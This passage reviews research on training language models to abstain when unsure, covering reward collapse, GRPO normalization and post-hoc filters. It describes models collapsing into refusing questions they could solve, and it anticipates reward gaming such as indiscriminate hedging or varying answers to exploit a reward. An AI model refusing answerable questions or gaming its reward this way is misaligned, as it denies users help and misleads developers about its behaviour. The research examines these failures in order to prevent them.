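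Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model can get stuck refusing nearly every question. If it answers with probability a, the training signal that changes a contains the factor a(1 − a). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should counteract the refusals, but the penalty's effect on a contains the same factor, so both signals shrink toward zero as refusals approach 100%. The model refuses easy questions too because its decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share.

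A 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. A larger model eventually recovered, though the team ran that test only once. Their proofs concern simplified models, and collapse isn't inevitable. In the TruthRL study, Qwen2.5-7B without documents gave more wrong answers than right ones on the main test before training, and it still answered about a third of the questions afterward.

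*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network (not a language model) that earned 1 point for solving a maze, c points for retreating to a safe square and nothing for failing. With c = 0.4, the network soon collapsed into always retreating under two standard training methods. With c = 0.1, it collapsed into almost never retreating under one of them. It behaved usefully only in a narrow range between these values.

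Their solution is to maximize a different quantity:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

The logarithm changes steeply at small probabilities, so the training signal doesn't vanish when success becomes rare. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest, this reduced a language model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and its correct answers by only 3.1 points. But the formula doesn't reproduce the threshold exactly. If one attempt in ten succeeds and c is 0.8, the total is highest when the model attempts the problem about 22% of the time, whereas under the threshold rule it would never attempt it.

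### Making the threshold adjustable

A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one kind of user, since a trivia player and a lawyer need different confidence thresholds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed stating the threshold in the question, but the first attempt to train a model this way failed because the model's behaviour barely changed with the stated threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces the failure to a routine step in GRPO, a popular training method. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are wrong and the other four are "I don't know". At a confidence threshold of 50% a wrong answer scores −1, and at 90% it scores −9. After the division, the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions +1 in both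 cases, so the larger penalty makes no difference. The size of the penalty retains some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

The same problem may affect TruthRL, which also uses GRPO. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which imply thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Accuracy on the answered questions was about 68%, 74% and 76%, a much smaller change than in the thresholds. Che and colleagues show that when answers become rare, the division turns every penalty into 1. A developer who chose λ = 4.5 to get a threshold of 82% would then be training toward a threshold of 50%.

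The remedy is to leave out the division and scale the rewards so that very high thresholds don't dominate training. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a version of Qwen3-4B trained this way increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested. These figures are averages over eight tests.

### Selecting answers afterwards

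A developer could instead train the model only to answer well and let a separate program withhold the doubtful answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, holding the number of answers equal. Without that control, a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy can seem better than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, even though the second might be just as accurate on its most confident 5%.

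They found that TruthRL's advantage came mainly from better answers. The original model had wrongly answered about 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined. When they instead filtered the original model's answers by semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong. Semantic entropy was therefore as good a guide to which answers to withhold as special training was.

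They then trained models for accuracy alone and added a filter that reads the model's internal activity. At equal coverage, this approach had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average and won 17 of 27 comparisons. This advantage is small and could be due to chance. The filter's practical benefit is that a developer can change its threshold without retraining the model.

Filters don't necessarily work on new kinds of question. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate checker for Qwen3-14B's answers. Compared with the model's own calibrated judgement of its answers, the checker raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and reduced the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. The team calibrated the checker only on the trivia questions, and on a second set of questions it scored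 higher than the model's own judgement but lower than a program that always abstained. They also tried reinforcement learning, which brought no consistent gain, though each run used only 504 training questions.

Most of these experiments used open models with no more than 30 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how often the newest commercial models answer wrongly instead of abstaining. The closest evidence comes from two tests. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models from late 2025 still answered too often when errors were heavily penalized, and in PhantomBench the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash explained many invented terms. Neither result suggests that commercial models abstain reliably.

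### Training on deleted context

Developers could train a model the way statisticians test imputation methods, by removing the passage that contains an answer and rewarding the model if its answers then vary across repeated samples or are marked as guesses.

Damani and colleagues have partly tested this. Answering each of their questions required two relevant paragraphs, and the researchers removed neither, one or both. Every prompt had eight paragraphs, so its length didn't reveal whether a relevant one was missing. After training, the model's stated confidence closely matched its accuracy on questions of this kind.

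A model may learn to recognize prompts with a deleted paragraph instead of learning to detect its own ignorance. The larger calibration error on other tasks is consistent with this, though those tasks also differ in other ways. A stronger test would train the model on one kind of gap and evaluate it on another, such as a fact missing from the weights or a detail that the user left out. It should also include prompts missing a passage that the model doesn't need. GPT-4o mini could name the Denver Broncos without the Super Bowl passage, so an abstention there would be an error.

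Random deletion also misrepresents real gaps, which are more common for obscure people and places. A model trained on the resulting data might learn that facts about a president are as likely to be missing as facts about a village doctor.

Training a model to spread its answers by the right amount is less well tested. Kang's models learned the spread of B and C answers that the researchers had chosen, but that spread was the same for every unfamiliar question. The studies above don't test whether a model can learn to narrow its answers gradually as more of a passage returns.

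### Scoring several draws together

Multiple imputation is judged on a set of draws, whereas most of these rewards score each answer separately. *CalibraRL* comes closest to scoring the set. It samples several answers to a question and uses them to estimate how likely the model is to be right when it answers. If one answer is right and four are wrong, a uniform prior gives an 89% probability (57/64) that the model's accuracy is below 50%. The reward for abstaining is then about 0.39 points. With four right and one wrong, it is about −0.39. If every response was an abstention, there is no evidence either way and the reward is zero. Across two models and three question sets, the full method, which also penalizes confident errors, reduced calibration error by 31% on average.

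This reward depends on how often the answers are right, and it doesn't ask whether wrong answers spread as widely as the evidence allows. A developer could reward that with a Brier score for the whole group:

−Σ (share of draws giving answer k − 1 if k is correct, otherwise 0)²

With many draws, the average score is highest when the shares match the true probabilities. With only eight, chance variation in the shares also lowers the score, so without a correction, the formula would favour too little spread. None of the training studies above tests such a reward for factual answers.

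It would also make single answers worse, since a randomly sampled answer is correct less often than the most likely one. The reward therefore makes sense only if a program collects several answers and shows the user how often each one appears. A reward for variety alone would be easy to exploit, since a model could get it by varying its answers to questions it can reliably answer correctly.

### Separating the reasons for a gap

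All the rewards above treat abstention as a single response, whether the model lacks a fact, nobody recorded it or it doesn't exist. Developers could reward a different reply in each case. For training questions, they could use documents they leave out of training for facts the model lacks, questions that historians list as open for unrecorded facts, and invented names for facts that don't exist.

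These studies don't test this either. Kaplan's results suggest a risk, because invented names made from parts of real ones have internal representations close to those of real places. Teaching a model that Bergadena doesn't exist might make it more likely to deny that some real town exists, just as teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece moved real places toward Greece. The model might also learn to recognize the style of the invented names. A fair test would include rare real names of the same form and penalize a false denial more heavily than "I don't know". Keeping the model close to a frozen copy might limit the damage, but that would need testing.

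### Keeping the mark

R-Tuning trains a model to add "I am unsure" to an uncertain answer when it gives it. Training on conversations could also reward the model for repeating that uncertainty when it later relies on the answer, for example when it works out a person's age from a guessed birth date. None of the studies above tests this either.

A model could satisfy such a reward by adding "probably" to everything that follows a guess. To prevent this, some conversations should have the user supply the true birthday halfway through, after which hedging the age would count as an error. Others should include a question unrelated to the birthday. The reward also has to cover the first answer. Otherwise, if users rate hedged replies lower and each later hedge slightly reduces the model's reward, the model would score highest by stating the original guess without a hedge.
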